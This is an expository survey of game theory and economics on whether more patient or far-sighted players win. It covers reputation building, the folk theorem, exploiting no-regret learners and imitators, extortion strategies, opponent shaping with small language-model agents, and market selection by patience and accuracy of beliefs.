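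Suppose a supermarket chain faces a new potential rival every year. If the rival stays out, the chain earns 2 and the rival earns 0. If the rival enters, the chain can share the market, which gives the chain 0 and the rival 0.5, or start a price war, in which the chain loses 1 and the rival loses 0.5. If there were only one year, the chain would earn more by sharing than by fighting, so a rival who knew this would enter. If the chain could commit to fighting every rival, they would all stay out and it would earn its Stackelberg payoff of 2 a year. Assume the first rival thinks there is a 1% chance that the chain's managers fight every time, whatever it costs.

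1. A rival enters only if it thinks the chance of a price war is 50% or less, because it would lose as much from a war as it would gain from sharing.
2. If a rival enters and the chain fights, the chain has done something that the rival gave at most a 50% chance. Managers who always fight were certain to do it. By Bayes' rule, the next rival therefore gives at least twice as high a probability to the chain having such managers.
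3. Starting from 1%, six price wars raise this probability to at least 64%. No rival enters after that, as long as the chain has never shared.
4. A chain that always fights therefore has to fight at most six times. Any patient chain is free to do the same, so in equilibrium it cannot earn less than this would bring.

In the worst case, all six wars come first. The chain's discounted average yearly payoff is then 3δ⁶ − 1, where δ is its discount factor. This is 0.59 when δ is 0.9, 1.82 when it is 0.99 and 1.98 when it is 0.999. If δ is below about 0.83, the payoff is negative, so the chain would do better to share every year. *Stochastic Control Approach to Reputation Games* (2016) uses the same idea, that a patient player can always imitate the committed type, to calculate a minimum payoff for any discount factor.

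Even if the first rival sees only a one-in-a-million chance that the chain always fights, the chain needs at most 19 price wars, and with a discount factor of 0.99 it is still guaranteed an average payoff of 1.48.

But some doubt about the patient player's motives is essential. Manea (2016) notes in *Reputation* that if opponents are certain of those motives, the patient player can end up with almost any payoff above a low minimum. Rivals might expect the chain to share the market and keep entering, and a price war would not change their minds because they would already be certain of its motives. If rivals have a little doubt, the patient chain can use its record to build the kind of commitment that short-sighted players had by nature in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

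A reputation also depends on what later opponents can see. *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (2022) identifies a class of games in which a patient player can secure its commitment payoff even if opponents remember very little of the past. But when opponents see a player's actions only imperfectly, a reputation for commitment may not last. *Reputation Effects* (Mailath, 2007) discusses both this result and the guaranteed minimum. They are compatible because the minimum is an average calculated at the start of the game, so a patient player can profit from a reputation for a long time before losing it.

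Building a reputation can also be too risky. In *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024), the players' actions affect the chance that the game ends for good. A reputation can then be useless even to a patient player whose actions everyone sees. If each price war in the example could bankrupt the supermarket chain, even a patient chain might not survive long enough to benefit from its reputation.

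### When the other side is also patient

Each rival in the supermarket example cares about only one year, so it stays out if it expects a price war. A permanent rival might enter anyway, hoping the chain will eventually give in. With a discount factor of 0.9, it would accept six years of losses if it were sure the chain would share the market afterwards. With a factor of 0.99, it would accept 68 years. The argument that the chain needs only a few price wars no longer works, because a more patient rival can hold out for longer.

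Klaus Schmidt showed in 1993 that a patient player can still secure nearly its Stackelberg payoff against a long-lived opponent if the player is much more patient than the opponent and if its best commitment holds the opponent down to the payoff the opponent can guarantee itself. The supermarket game meets the second condition because a rival can always earn 0 by staying out. If the chain is also far more patient than the rival, even a long struggle takes up only a small part of the chain's effective horizon.

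Equal patience can remove the guarantee, even in games where both players want the same outcome. Cripps and Thomas found in 1997 that if the players are equally patient and one starts with only a very small suspicion that the other is committed, the player trying to build a reputation can end up with little more than the minimum payoff it can guarantee itself.

According to *Competition, Reputation, and Market Power*, a sufficiently patient player can do extremely well against one opponent, but competition from several long-lived opponents can severely limit its ability to build a reputation.

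### The folk theorem

The folk theorem gives a more general reason to doubt that patience favours either side when both have it. It states that if players in an endlessly repeated game are patient enough, almost any pair of average payoffs can arise in equilibrium, as long as the payoffs are possible in the game and give each player more than it could guarantee itself.

In the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, mutual cooperation gives each player 5, mutual defection gives each 1, and a player who defects alone gets 6 while the other gets 0. Suppose Ann defects in three rounds out of every four and Bo always cooperates. Ann averages 5.75 a round and Bo averages 1.25. If either departs from this pattern, both defect forever.

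With discount factors of 0.95, neither Ann nor Bo gains by departing from this pattern. Bo accepts the poor deal because refusing it would leave him with a payoff of 1 per round. Ann cooperates in every fourth round because otherwise she would lose all her later gains. The same pattern with the roles reversed is also an equilibrium, and so are constant cooperation and constant defection.

Ann and Bo are equally patient in all of these equilibria, so patience cannot explain who gets more. Their patience does make it possible for both to do better than they would under constant defection. But which outcome they reach depends on what each expects the other to do, and those expectations may come from custom or past play.

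Alternating-offers bargaining avoids this problem because the players can only wait during a disagreement. In *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, Busch and Wen (1995) instead let the players' payoffs during a disagreement depend on another game between them. For instance, a union negotiating a new contract might choose each week whether to strike or keep working under the old terms. The model can then have many equilibria, and the two discount factors alone no longer determine how the players divide the pie.

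## Far-sighted players against learners and imitators

The folk theorem allows many outcomes when both players are patient. Much of that uncertainty disappears if one of them follows a simple rule for adapting to past results. A far-sighted player who knows the rule can work out how the other will respond to any sequence of moves, and choose the sequence that earns the most over the whole game. The far-sighted player gains a large advantage against some common learning rules, but almost none against rules that merely copy whoever is ahead.

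### Learners without regret

A learner's regret is how much more it would have earned, in hindsight, by playing its best single action in every round. For a no-regret learner, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the game gets longer. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, asked how much a planner can earn against such a learner.

Under mild conditions, a planner facing a no-regret learner can provably earn nearly its Stackelberg payoff per round. It plays the mix of actions it would commit to if it moved first, adjusted slightly so that the learner has only one best response. Every other response gives the learner a lower payoff, so a no-regret learner can choose those responses in only a small share of rounds. The planner only needs an opponent that learns from its own payoffs, whereas a patient player building a reputation needs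 opponents who suspect that it is committed.

In some cases the planner cannot earn more than the Stackelberg payoff. If one player's gain is always the other's loss, as in chess or poker, that payoff is only what the planner would get against a perfect opponent, so foresight adds nothing in the long run. The same limit applies if the learner has only two actions, or if it meets a stricter condition called no swap regret. A learner meets this condition if, in hindsight, it would have gained little by replacing any one of its actions with another in all the rounds where it played that action.

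Outside these cases, the planner can do much better against a learner that favours whichever action would have earned the most so far, as many standard algorithms do. Deng and colleagues give an example, shown here with one small payoff set to 0.1. The planner chooses the row, and its payoff is listed first.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

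The planner's Stackelberg payoff in this game is 0. But suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds and the planner plays Top for the first half and Bottom for the second.

1. In the first 500 rounds, Left earns the learner the most, so it plays Left and the planner earns 0. By the end of this period, Left would have earned the learner 50 in total, Right 0 and Middle −500.
2. Once the planner switches to Bottom, Left's total falls by 1 a round. After 50 rounds it has dropped to 0, and the learner changes to Right.
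3. Middle is now the learner's best reply, but its total is still far below zero because of the first half and only catches up in the last round. The learner therefore stays with Right for 450 rounds, and the planner earns 2 in each.

The planner finishes with 900 and the learner with 0. The learner has no regret, because no single action played throughout would have earned it more than 0. But it has swap regret, because playing Middle instead of Right in those last 450 rounds would have earned it 450.

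This plan requires a long horizon. Bottom is the only row that can give the planner a positive payoff, but a planner who played it from the start would push the learner to Middle and lose 2 in almost every round. The planner also has to know when the game ends. If play continued after round 1,000, the learner would move to Middle and the planner would lose 2 a round. It would lose just as much at first if it went back to Top.

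Deng and colleagues left open how to compute the best plan in general, and *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025) gives reason to doubt that any fast method exists. As with the short-sighted poker players, a planner needs computing power and knowledge of its opponent as well as a long horizon.

### Extortion in the prisoner's dilemma

In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that one player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can exploit another without calculating anything during play. According to *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*, they proved that a player who remembers only the previous round can force a fixed linear relationship between the two players' payoffs, whatever the other does.

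With the payoffs used earlier (5 each for mutual cooperation; 1 each for mutual defection; 6 for a lone defector and 0 for the other player), cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 point and raises the other player's by 5. An extortioner can cooperate with probability one half if the rival cooperated in the last round, and defect if the rival defected.

Suppose the rival cooperates in a share c of all rounds. The extortioner then cooperates half as often, and over a long game the average payoffs per round are:

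extortioner: 1 + 5c − 0.5c = 1 + 4.5c

rival: 1 + 2.5c − c = 1 + 1.5c

However the rival plays, the extortioner's gain over mutual defection is three times the rival's. The rival earns the most by always cooperating, which gives it 2.5 a round. The extortioner then earns 5.5, more than the 5 it would get from mutual cooperation.

Against an extortioner, a rival that keeps adjusting its strategy to raise its own payoff will end up cooperating fully. In Press and Dyson's abstract, quoted in *Extortion and cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012), the best response of such a player is "to accede to the extortion". A rival that understands the extortioner's rule can instead refuse to cooperate. It then loses 1.5 points a round while the extortioner loses 4.5, which may persuade the extortioner to offer better terms. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player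 proposes how to divide a sum and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing.

The extortioner has an advantage because it never adapts, while its rival adapts and considers only how its own payoff changes. Someone with foresight may have chosen the extortioner's rule, but following it takes no foresight.

*Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* tested such rules in laboratory games between people and computer programs. When the games were long enough and people knew they were playing a computer, extortionate programs earned more than generous ones. More than half of the extortionate programs averaged a higher score than mutual cooperation would have given them. People might resist more if they thought a person was exploiting them, as many did by rejecting unfair offers in the bargaining experiments.

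### Why extortion spreads poorly

Extortioners do badly against each other. Each cooperates only half as often as the other, so they soon fall into what The Aperiodical, a mathematics news site, calls "a rut of constantly defecting", and both earn 1 a round.

Suppose a population contains only extortioners and players who always cooperate. An extortioner earns 5.5 against a cooperator and 1 against another extortioner. A cooperator earns 5 against another cooperator and 2.5 against an extortioner. If almost everyone is an extortioner, a cooperator loses every match by 3 points but still averages 2.5, while the extortioners average about 1. Cooperators therefore become more common until a quarter of the population are extortioners. Both types then average about 4.4, compared with the 5 everyone would earn without extortioners.

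Extortion does even worse among tit-for-tat players, who copy their rival's last move. An extortioner and a tit-for-tat player soon both defect constantly and earn 1 each, while two tit-for-tat players who start by cooperating earn 5 each.

In 2013, Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, and separately Adami and Hintze, found that extortion was not a stable outcome in large evolving populations. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* also describes extortionate strategies as evolutionarily unstable. Hilbe and colleagues found that extortion did better in very small populations, and when members of one population played only against members of another, so that extortioners never met each other. With two populations, the one that evolved more slowly benefited, which fits the idea that an extortioner gains by leaving the other side to adapt.

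### Shaping how an opponent learns

Machine-learning researchers have built programs that learn to influence an opponent's learning, a technique called opponent shaping. Ordinary learning programs treat the opponent as a fixed part of the environment, and when two of them play the repeated prisoner's dilemma, they usually end up defecting.

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, describe the main methods. The best-known early one is LOLA, short for Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness. Let θ₁ be the settings of a program's strategy, θ₂ those of its opponent's, and V₁(θ₁, θ₂) the program's expected payoff. An ordinary learner changes θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂). LOLA instead changes θ₁ to raise

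V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

where Δθ₂ is the opponent's next learning step. This step depends on θ₁, so LOLA can choose settings that lead the opponent to learn something useful to it. When two LOLA programs played the repeated prisoner's dilemma, they arrived at tit-for-tat. But LOLA looks only one learning step ahead and has to know how its opponent learns.

M-FOS, or Model-Free Opponent Shaping, has a longer horizon than LOLA. It treats the whole series of games, including the opponent's updates between them, as one long game, and learns to raise its total payoff without needing to know the opponent's learning rule. M-FOS outperformed LOLA in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which supports the claim that a longer horizon helps, although the two methods also differ in other ways. FURTHER, a related method, has the longest horizon of the three. It is designed to maximise its average payoff once all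 the programs' behaviour has settled down.

Garcia Segura and colleagues extended this approach to language models with a method called ShapeLLM. Both players were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google model from 2024, and each game lasted 20 rounds. The ordinary learner updated after every game to raise its score in a single game. The shaper updated once every five games to raise its total score over all 100 rounds, so its training covered several of its opponent's updates. The shaper also saw a running count of past outcomes. The table shows average payoffs per round after training.

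| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, players scored 3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection, while a lone defector scored 4 and the other player 0. The shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the opponent cooperating, and finally reduced it almost to nothing.

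These gains depended a lot on the opponent being weak. In the prisoner's dilemma, the opponent could have earned at least 1 a round by always defecting. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, Deng and colleagues' theorem rules out a lasting gain against a no-regret learner. The shaper played heads and tails about equally often, so its opponent would have roughly broken even by always choosing heads. The researchers had cut the ordinary learner's learning rate to a tenth of its usual value for this game, because the learner otherwise settled on a fixed choice. The scores were also measured after both models had stopped learning, so they do not show whether the opponent would eventually have recovered.

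To check whether extra information could explain the shaper's success, the researchers gave one of two ordinary learners a count of earlier outcomes in the same game. The results in the prisoner's dilemma and matching pennies hardly changed. However, the shaper's count carried over from one game to the next, so the experiment does not fully separate the effect of a longer horizon from that of a longer memory.

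Shaping can also help the opponent. In the stag hunt, both players do best if they hunt a stag together, but hunting a hare alone is safer. Most pairs of ordinary learners settled on hares, whereas the shaper led its opponent to join it in hunting stags. All these results come from one small model choosing between two moves, and larger models that can negotiate in words may behave differently.

### Why imitators are hard to beat

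An imitator is as predictable as a learner but much harder to exploit. In *Unbeatable Imitation*, Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2010) studied a rule that copies the rival's last action if the rival earned more and otherwise repeats its own. They matched the imitator with the strongest opponent they could define, one that is infinitely patient, never makes a mistake, knows what the imitator will do, and wants only to maximise its total lead. In many games, even this opponent can gain only a limited lead. *When is tit-for-tat unbeatable?* (2013), by the same economists, extends the result to a wider class of imitators that includes tit-for-tat players.

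Their example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, they get 3 each. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. If neither swerves, both get 0. Suppose a planner faces a tit-for-tat player who starts by swerving.

| Round | Planner | Tit-for-tat player | Planner's payoff | Tit-for-tat player's payoff | Planner's total lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
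| 1 | straight | swerve | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | swerve | straight | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | straight | swerve | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | swerve | straight | 1 | 4 | 0 |

The planner gains 3 points in the first round, but it can do so again only if the tit-for-tat player swerves again. The planner has to swerve first to make that happen, which loses the 3 points it gained. Its lead therefore never exceeds 3, however long the game lasts.

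A player using the imitation rule is even less forgiving. Once the planner has gone straight and earned more, the imitator goes straight for the rest of the game. To keep the lead, the planner has to go straight too, and both earn 0 in every round from then on. After ten rounds, the planner has 4 points and the imitator has 1. If the planner had swerved every time, both would have 30.

The proof applies to games in which every action has a score, and a player's lead in a round equals the score of its own action minus the score of its rival's. In chicken, going straight scores 3 and swerving scores 0. The imitator either copies the planner's previous action or already has one that scores at least as much, so its next action cancels whatever the planner's previous action added to the planner's lead. Over the whole game, only the planner's final action and the imitator's first are not cancelled,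 so the planner's total lead can't exceed the largest possible lead in a single round.

Every symmetric two-player game with two actions has such scores, including the prisoner's dilemma. So do standard models of two firms competing on price or quantity, and of two people contributing to a public good.

Rock-paper-scissors has no such scores, because each action beats one of the others and loses to the third. A planner that has just won with paper knows that the imitator will play paper next, so it plays scissors, and can win every round this way. Duersch and colleagues proved that a planner can build an unlimited lead over a player using the imitation rule only if the game contains a similar cycle, in which every action loses to another in relative payoff.

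Tit-for-tat is easier to exploit than the imitation rule because it also copies bad moves. In one three-action game, a planner can gain 8 points on a tit-for-tat player every three rounds by repeating a cycle of moves. This doesn't work against the imitation rule, because the imitator never switches once it has copied the one action that no other action beats.

The theorem is strong evidence that a longer horizon does not always bring a higher relative payoff, because it assumes an opponent who sees at least as far ahead as any real competitor could. But it covers only symmetric two-player games, and it does not guarantee the imitator a high absolute payoff.

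### People against learning programs

The idea for the theorem came from an experiment in *Rage Against the Machines* (Dürsch, Kolb and colleagues, 2008). In it, 681 people, most of them online, each ran one of two firms for 40 rounds while a computer program ran the other. In each round, both firms chose how much to produce (Cournot competition). The price was 109 minus their combined output, and each unit cost 1 to make.

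If both firms produce 36, neither can gain by changing its output alone, and each earns 1,296 a round. If one firm commits to producing 54 and its rival makes its best reply, 27, the leader earns 1,458 and the follower 729. If both produce 54, they earn nothing.

The participants did not know which of five learning rules their program followed. A best-response program chose the best reply to the person's last output, while a fictitious-play program used all past outputs. The other three programs repeated outputs that had paid well before, adjusted their output by trial and error, or imitated whichever firm had earned more. On average, people earned more than every program except the imitator.

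Many people exploited the best-response program by producing about 54 and letting it adapt. One successful participant produced 55 in all 40 rounds. Another repeated a cycle of four outputs that has a higher expected profit, but finished slightly behind because the first was luckier. The table shows how the cycle works without the random variation that the researchers added to the program's choices.

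| Person's output | Program's output | Person's profit | Program's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 108 | 33 | −108 | −33 |
| 70 | 0 | 2,660 | 0 |
| 54 | 19 | 1,890 | 665 |
| 42 | 27 | 1,638 | 1,053 |

The person floods the market in the first round, taking a loss but driving the program out in the next. The program then comes back gradually while the person collects three rounds of high profits. The cycle's expected profit is 1,520 a round, only 2 points less than the best possible cycle's. The person can get most of this gain without such careful planning by always producing 54, which earns 1,458.

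Dürsch and colleagues also simulated a player that knew exactly what the program would do next but ignored how its own choice would affect later rounds. Participants who had played before earned more than this simulated player against the best-response, trial-and-error and reinforcement programs, even though they could not predict the next move. They could only have done so by influencing later moves, which is good evidence that foresight was valuable. Luck also helped against the reinforcement program, which sometimes got stuck at a very low output. The highest scorer benefited from this and averaged 2,117 a round.

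Against the imitator, first-time players earned less than half as much as they did against the best-response, fictitious-play and trial-and-error programs. Even the best first-time player earned less than 1,296 a round, although a programming error had made the imitator slightly less aggressive than intended. Whenever the price is above cost, the firm that produces more also earns more, so the imitator copies its rival's output when that is higher and doesn't cut back when its own is higher.

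Once the imitator produces 54, a far-sighted rival cannot make it produce less, because no other output earns more than an output of 54 does in direct competition. The rival maximizes its own profit by producing 27, which earns it 729 while the imitator earns 1,458. To avoid earning less than the imitator, it must also produce 54, and then neither earns anything. A planner that maximizes its own payoff therefore ends up in the follower's position, the same position into which people pushed the best-response program.

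The programs rank differently when judged by their own profits. The fictitious-play program earned the most, with profits that levelled off above 1,000 a round, even though its human opponents earned more than it did. The imitator earned more than its opponents on average, but its profits fell as the game went on.

### When firms can change their rule

The economist Burkhard Schipper showed in 2009 that imitators earn more than best responders when both compete in the same market. He conjectured that if firms could change their rule, imitation would eventually take over. *Evolving Rules* (Ding, Weidenholzer and Zhang, 2025) found that it would not necessarily do so. The study tests whether the rule that wins each contest also survives. It does not compare planning horizons, because firms using either rule consider only the previous round.

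Ding and colleagues modeled firms that occasionally reconsider their rule and tend to adopt one that has earned a high average profit. The firms also make rare mistakes in choosing outputs and rules. Ding and colleagues proved that all firms end up using the same rule, and that either rule can prevail in the long run.

Suppose, for example, that both firms in the experiment imitate and have produced 54 for five rounds, earning nothing. One firm then switches to best response by mistake and produces 27. It earns 729 in that round, while the imitator earns 1,458. But each firm judges its rule by the average profit since it adopted it. The best responder's average is 729, and the imitator's is 1,458 divided by six rounds, or 243. The imitator may therefore switch to best response too, even though it has just earned twice as much as its rival. If it does, both firms settle at 36 and earn 1,296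 each.

A single mistake can also start the change in the other direction. If one of two best responders switches to imitation, it keeps producing 36 and earns the same as before. Since both rules now earn the same profit, the other firm may switch too. Once both are imitators, a firm that raises its output by mistake earns more than its rival, and the rival copies it. This can return both firms to an output of 54 and zero profit.

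If firms make mistakes about rules less often than about outputs, these are the only two long-run outcomes. If both kinds of mistake are equally common, imitators can also settle at a range of other outputs. With more than two firms, that range can include the low output that maximizes their joint profit.

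## Patient traders and accurate traders in markets

A far-sighted player can gain by influencing a single opponent, but in a large market each trader is usually too small to influence anyone. Patience can still help, because patient people save more and earn a return on their savings. This argument is the oldest version in economics of the claim that longer horizons win. Later work added that a patient trader who forecasts badly can lose everything to a less patient one who forecasts well.

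### Ramsey's conjecture

The mathematician Frank Ramsey ended a 1928 paper on saving with the conjecture that a society whose members differ in patience would divide into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level" (quoted in Mitra and Sorger, 2013, *On Ramsey's conjecture*).

Suppose a patient household has a yearly discount factor of 0.98 and an impatient one has 0.96. The patient household will postpone spending for any return above about 2% a year, while the impatient one needs more than about 4%. If capital earns 3%, the patient household saves and the impatient one spends more than its income. Each extra machine adds less to output than the one before, so the return falls as capital builds up. It eventually settles at about 2%, where the patient household has no reason to save more. By then the impatient household has spent everything it owned.

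Becker (1980) proved a version of this for households that can't borrow. The economy has only one state in which nothing changes from year to year, and in that state the most patient household owns all the capital and everyone else lives on wages. For example, if there are two households, each earning a wage of 10, and capital worth 300 returns 6 a year, the patient household has an income of 16 and the other has 10. Bewley (1982) showed that if households can borrow freely against their future wages, all but the most patient end up consuming nothing.

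The impatient household preferred to spend early and, judged by its own discount factor, did as well as it could. Ramsey's conjecture is therefore about who ends up with the wealth, not about who gets more of what they want.

Becker's proof also does not establish whether an economy ever reaches the unchanging state. According to Mitra and Sorger, economists who modelled time in separate periods found examples that never do. In one, impatient households keep regaining some capital, and in another, even the most patient household repeatedly runs out. Mitra and Sorger proved that if time runs continuously, the most patient household owns all the capital from some date on, whatever the starting distribution.

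Newcomers can also prevent the most patient households from ending up with all the capital. *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation* (Bouché and Pakhnin, 2025) models a population that grows as households with no wealth arrive. In some of these economies, less patient households hold capital permanently. Public debt, a wage tax or a capital subsidy can move an economy from Ramsey's outcome to this one.

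### The survival index

The households in Ramsey's and Becker's models know the future returns on their savings. In *The Market Organism*, Blume and Easley (2006) asked what happens when traders differ in both patience and the accuracy of their beliefs.

In each round of their model, chance picks one of several outcomes, with the same probabilities every time. Each trader has a discount factor and a fixed belief about those probabilities. Markets are complete, which means that traders can buy and sell a claim on every possible outcome, such as a ticket that pays 1 if it rains tomorrow and nothing otherwise. The total amount available to consume stays within fixed limits. Each trader then has a score:

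survival index = log(discount factor) − relative entropy

Relative entropy measures how far the trader's beliefs are from the truth. If outcome s has a true probability of pₛ and the trader believes it is qₛ, the relative entropy is the sum over all outcomes of

pₛ × log(pₛ/qₛ)

It is zero if the trader is exactly right and positive otherwise. All logarithms here are natural ones.

Blume and Easley proved that any trader whose index is below the highest in the market vanishes, meaning its consumption shrinks to zero in the long run. The proof compares the traders' marginal utilities, written u′, which are the values they put on one more unit of consumption. A trader's marginal utility rises without limit as its consumption falls to zero.

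1. Before trading starts, a trader values a unit of consumption t rounds later, after a particular sequence of outcomes, at βᵗ × q × u′. Here β is its discount factor and q is the probability it gives to that sequence. Everyone faces the same price for that unit, and each trader buys or sells until its valuation is in line with the price. For any two traders, the ratio of these valuations is therefore a constant, K, at every date and after every sequence:

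 β₁ᵗ × q₁ × u₁′ = K × β₂ᵗ × q₂ × u₂′

2. Rearranging gives the ratio of marginal utilities:

 u₂′/u₁′ = (β₁/β₂)ᵗ × (q₁/q₂)/K

We take the logarithm of both sides and divide by t. Over a long time, the frequency of each outcome approaches its true probability, so the right-hand side approaches trader 1's survival index minus trader 2's.

3. If trader 1 has the lower index, the ratio u₂′/u₁′ shrinks to zero. But u₂′ can't shrink to zero, because trader 2 can never consume more than the limited total. So u₁′ must grow without limit, which means that trader 1's consumption shrinks to zero.

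This argument does not depend on how much either trader dislikes risk. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), Blume and Easley show that only discount factors and beliefs determine who survives in a much wider range of economies, as long as markets are complete.

### Betting on a fair coin

Suppose the traders bet on a fair coin. If a trader believes the probability of heads is 0.6, the relative entropy of that belief is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.4), or 0.0204. The table compares an accurate trader with two traders who are more patient but wrong about the probability of heads.

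| Discount factor | Believed chance of heads | Log of discount factor | Relative entropy | Survival index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.50 | −0.0202 | 0 | −0.0202 |
| 0.99 | 0.60 | −0.0101 | 0.0204 | −0.0305 |
| 0.99 | 0.55 | −0.0101 | 0.0050 | −0.0151 |

A patient trader who believes the probability is 0.6 is eventually driven out of the market by the accurate trader. If the patient trader believes it is 0.55, it drives out the accurate trader instead, even though its belief is still wrong and never changes.

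The reason is easiest to see if the traders have logarithmic utility, meaning they value each doubling of consumption equally. Each trader then spends a fixed share of its wealth every round, equal to one minus its discount factor, so the accurate trader spends 2% and the patient ones 1%. When the accurate trader bets against a patient trader who puts the probability at 0.6, it gains about 2% a round on its rival, which is more than the extra 1% it spends. Against one who puts the probability at 0.55, it gains only about 0.5% a round, which is less than the extra 1%.

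Once the patient trader, who believes heads has a 55% chance, has taken over the market, the prices of claims on heads and tails imply that same chance. If the traders were equally patient, the one whose belief was closest to the truth would set the prices instead. Competition can therefore leave market prices less accurate than the best trader's forecast.

Selection is also slow. With log utility, the wealth of the trader who believes 0.6 halves relative to the accurate trader's about every 68 rounds. The trader who believes 0.55 takes about 135 rounds to double its wealth relative to the accurate trader's. Luck can hide these trends for many rounds. After 100 rounds, the trader who believes 0.6 has a 31% chance of being richer relative to the accurate trader than it was at the start, and after 1,000 rounds the chance is about 5%. If a round is a year, few investors or firms would last long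 enough for the index to determine how they end up.

The value of extra patience depends on how patient a trader's rivals are. For long horizons, the log of the discount factor is close to −1 divided by the effective horizon. The next table shows how wrong a trader can be about the coin and still take over from an accurate rival whose effective horizon is a tenth as long.

| Accurate trader's effective horizon, in rounds | Patient trader's effective horizon, in rounds | Highest belief in heads with which the patient trader takes over |
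|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.57 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.52 |

A longer horizon can compensate for very poor forecasts among impatient traders, but it compensates for very little among traders who are already patient, so their success depends almost entirely on accuracy. In the reinforcement-learning experiments, a longer horizon amplified the errors in a poor model, whereas the effects of patience and error are additive in Blume and Easley's formula.

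### Where the result fails

An accurate trader can take wealth from a mistaken one only if the two can bet on what they disagree about. Real markets are incomplete, because traders can't trade claims on every event that affects them. Blume and Easley mention an incomplete market in which an overoptimistic trader saves too much and ends up dominating.

Coury and Sciubba (2009) proved in *Belief Heterogeneity and Survival in Incomplete Markets* that an impatient trader with wrong beliefs can also survive. They started with two traders, one of them accurate, who did not want to trade with each other. They then gave the other trader a lower discount factor and wrong beliefs, chosen so that neither trader wanted to trade.

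Suppose two farmers can lend to each other but can't insure their harvests. One is impatient and would normally borrow, but she also wrongly expects a drought, which makes her want to save. If the two motives cancel out, she neither borrows nor lends and lives off her own harvest year after year. If the farmers could trade drought insurance, her more accurate neighbour could sell it to her at a high price every year and gradually take her wealth.

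The result can also fail if the economy grows quickly. The third step of the proof requires a limit on total consumption, because otherwise trader 2's marginal utility could shrink to zero as the trader got richer. Massari (2017), in *Markets with heterogeneous beliefs*, notes that without that limit, traders' attitudes to risk affect their survival by influencing how much they save, as Yan showed in 2008.

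Let a be the percentage by which a trader's marginal utility falls when its consumption rises by 1%. With log utility, a is 1. If a is constant for each trader, steady economic growth lowers a trader's index by a times the growth rate. Suppose the economy grows by 2% a round and has two accurate traders. One has a discount factor of 0.99 and an a of 2, so its index is about −0.050. The other has a discount factor of 0.98 and an a of 1, so its index is about −0.040. The less patient trader takes over, although it would have vanished without growth. The more patient trader saves less because it expects to be richer later and cares much less about extra consumption once it is rich.

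A third exception involves markets with a continuum of traders, meaning infinitely many whose beliefs cover a whole range. Massari (2019), in *Market selection in large economies*, starts with an urn that holds one red and one white ball. In each round, traders bet on the colour of a ball that is drawn at random and then put back with another of the same colour. Insiders see the contents of the urn before each draw, so they know the true probabilities. Each outsider believes in one fixed probability of red, and the outsiders' probabilities together cover every value between 0 and 1. All traders have the same discount factor and the same a, which is below 1.

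The insiders almost certainly vanish. In any run of draws, the share of red balls settles at some value, and a few outsiders happen to have believed in that value from the start. As a group, the outsiders bet as accurately as the insiders. But each outsider expects high returns from betting on the probability it believes in, and when a is below 1, traders who expect higher returns save more. The outsiders therefore win by saving more, as in Ramsey's conjecture, even though all the traders are equally patient.

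This process is much slower than selection in the coin example. If a is 0.5, the insiders' consumption relative to the outsiders' falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, so falling to a tenth takes 100 times as many rounds. Prices still become correct in the long run, although the traders who were always correct have lost their wealth.

### Betting one round at a time

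The log-utility trader in Blume and Easley's coin market chooses its bets without looking beyond the next toss. It divides its investment between heads and tails according to the probability it assigns to each. Betting to maximize the expected logarithm of wealth is called the Kelly rule, after John Kelly, who published it in 1956.

A trader betting on the same fair coin, which either triples a stake or wipes it out, could stake only part of its wealth each time. The table shows what happens over 100 rounds if the trader starts with 1 and wins exactly half of them.

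| Share of wealth staked each round | A win multiplies wealth by | A loss multiplies wealth by | Wealth after 50 wins and 50 losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 | 0.9 | 47 |
| 25% | 1.5 | 0.75 | 361 |
| 50% | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 75% | 2.5 | 0.25 | less than a billionth |
| 100% | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The Kelly rule recommends staking 25%. Final wealth is the starting wealth multiplied by one growth factor per round, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per round:

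log(final wealth) = log(starting wealth) + log(growth in round 1) + log(growth in round 2) + …

Each round's bet affects only that round's term, so a trader who maximizes each term's expected value also maximizes the expected value of the sum. The trader can do this without knowing what bets will be available later or how many rounds remain. Planning all 100 rounds in advance would lead to the same choices.

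A trader who planned all 100 rounds to maximise its average final wealth would instead stake everything every time, like the trader in the earlier example, and almost certainly be ruined. Long-run growth here depends on the trader's attitude to risk, not on how far ahead it plans. Planning further ahead does matter if a bet changes later opportunities, for instance when a large trader moves prices or an asset takes months to sell.

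Patience still matters under the Kelly rule. The log-utility trader looks one round ahead when it chooses its bets, but the share of wealth it saves equals its discount factor. If two Kelly traders have equally accurate beliefs, one who spends 1% of its wealth each round will outgrow one who spends 2%.

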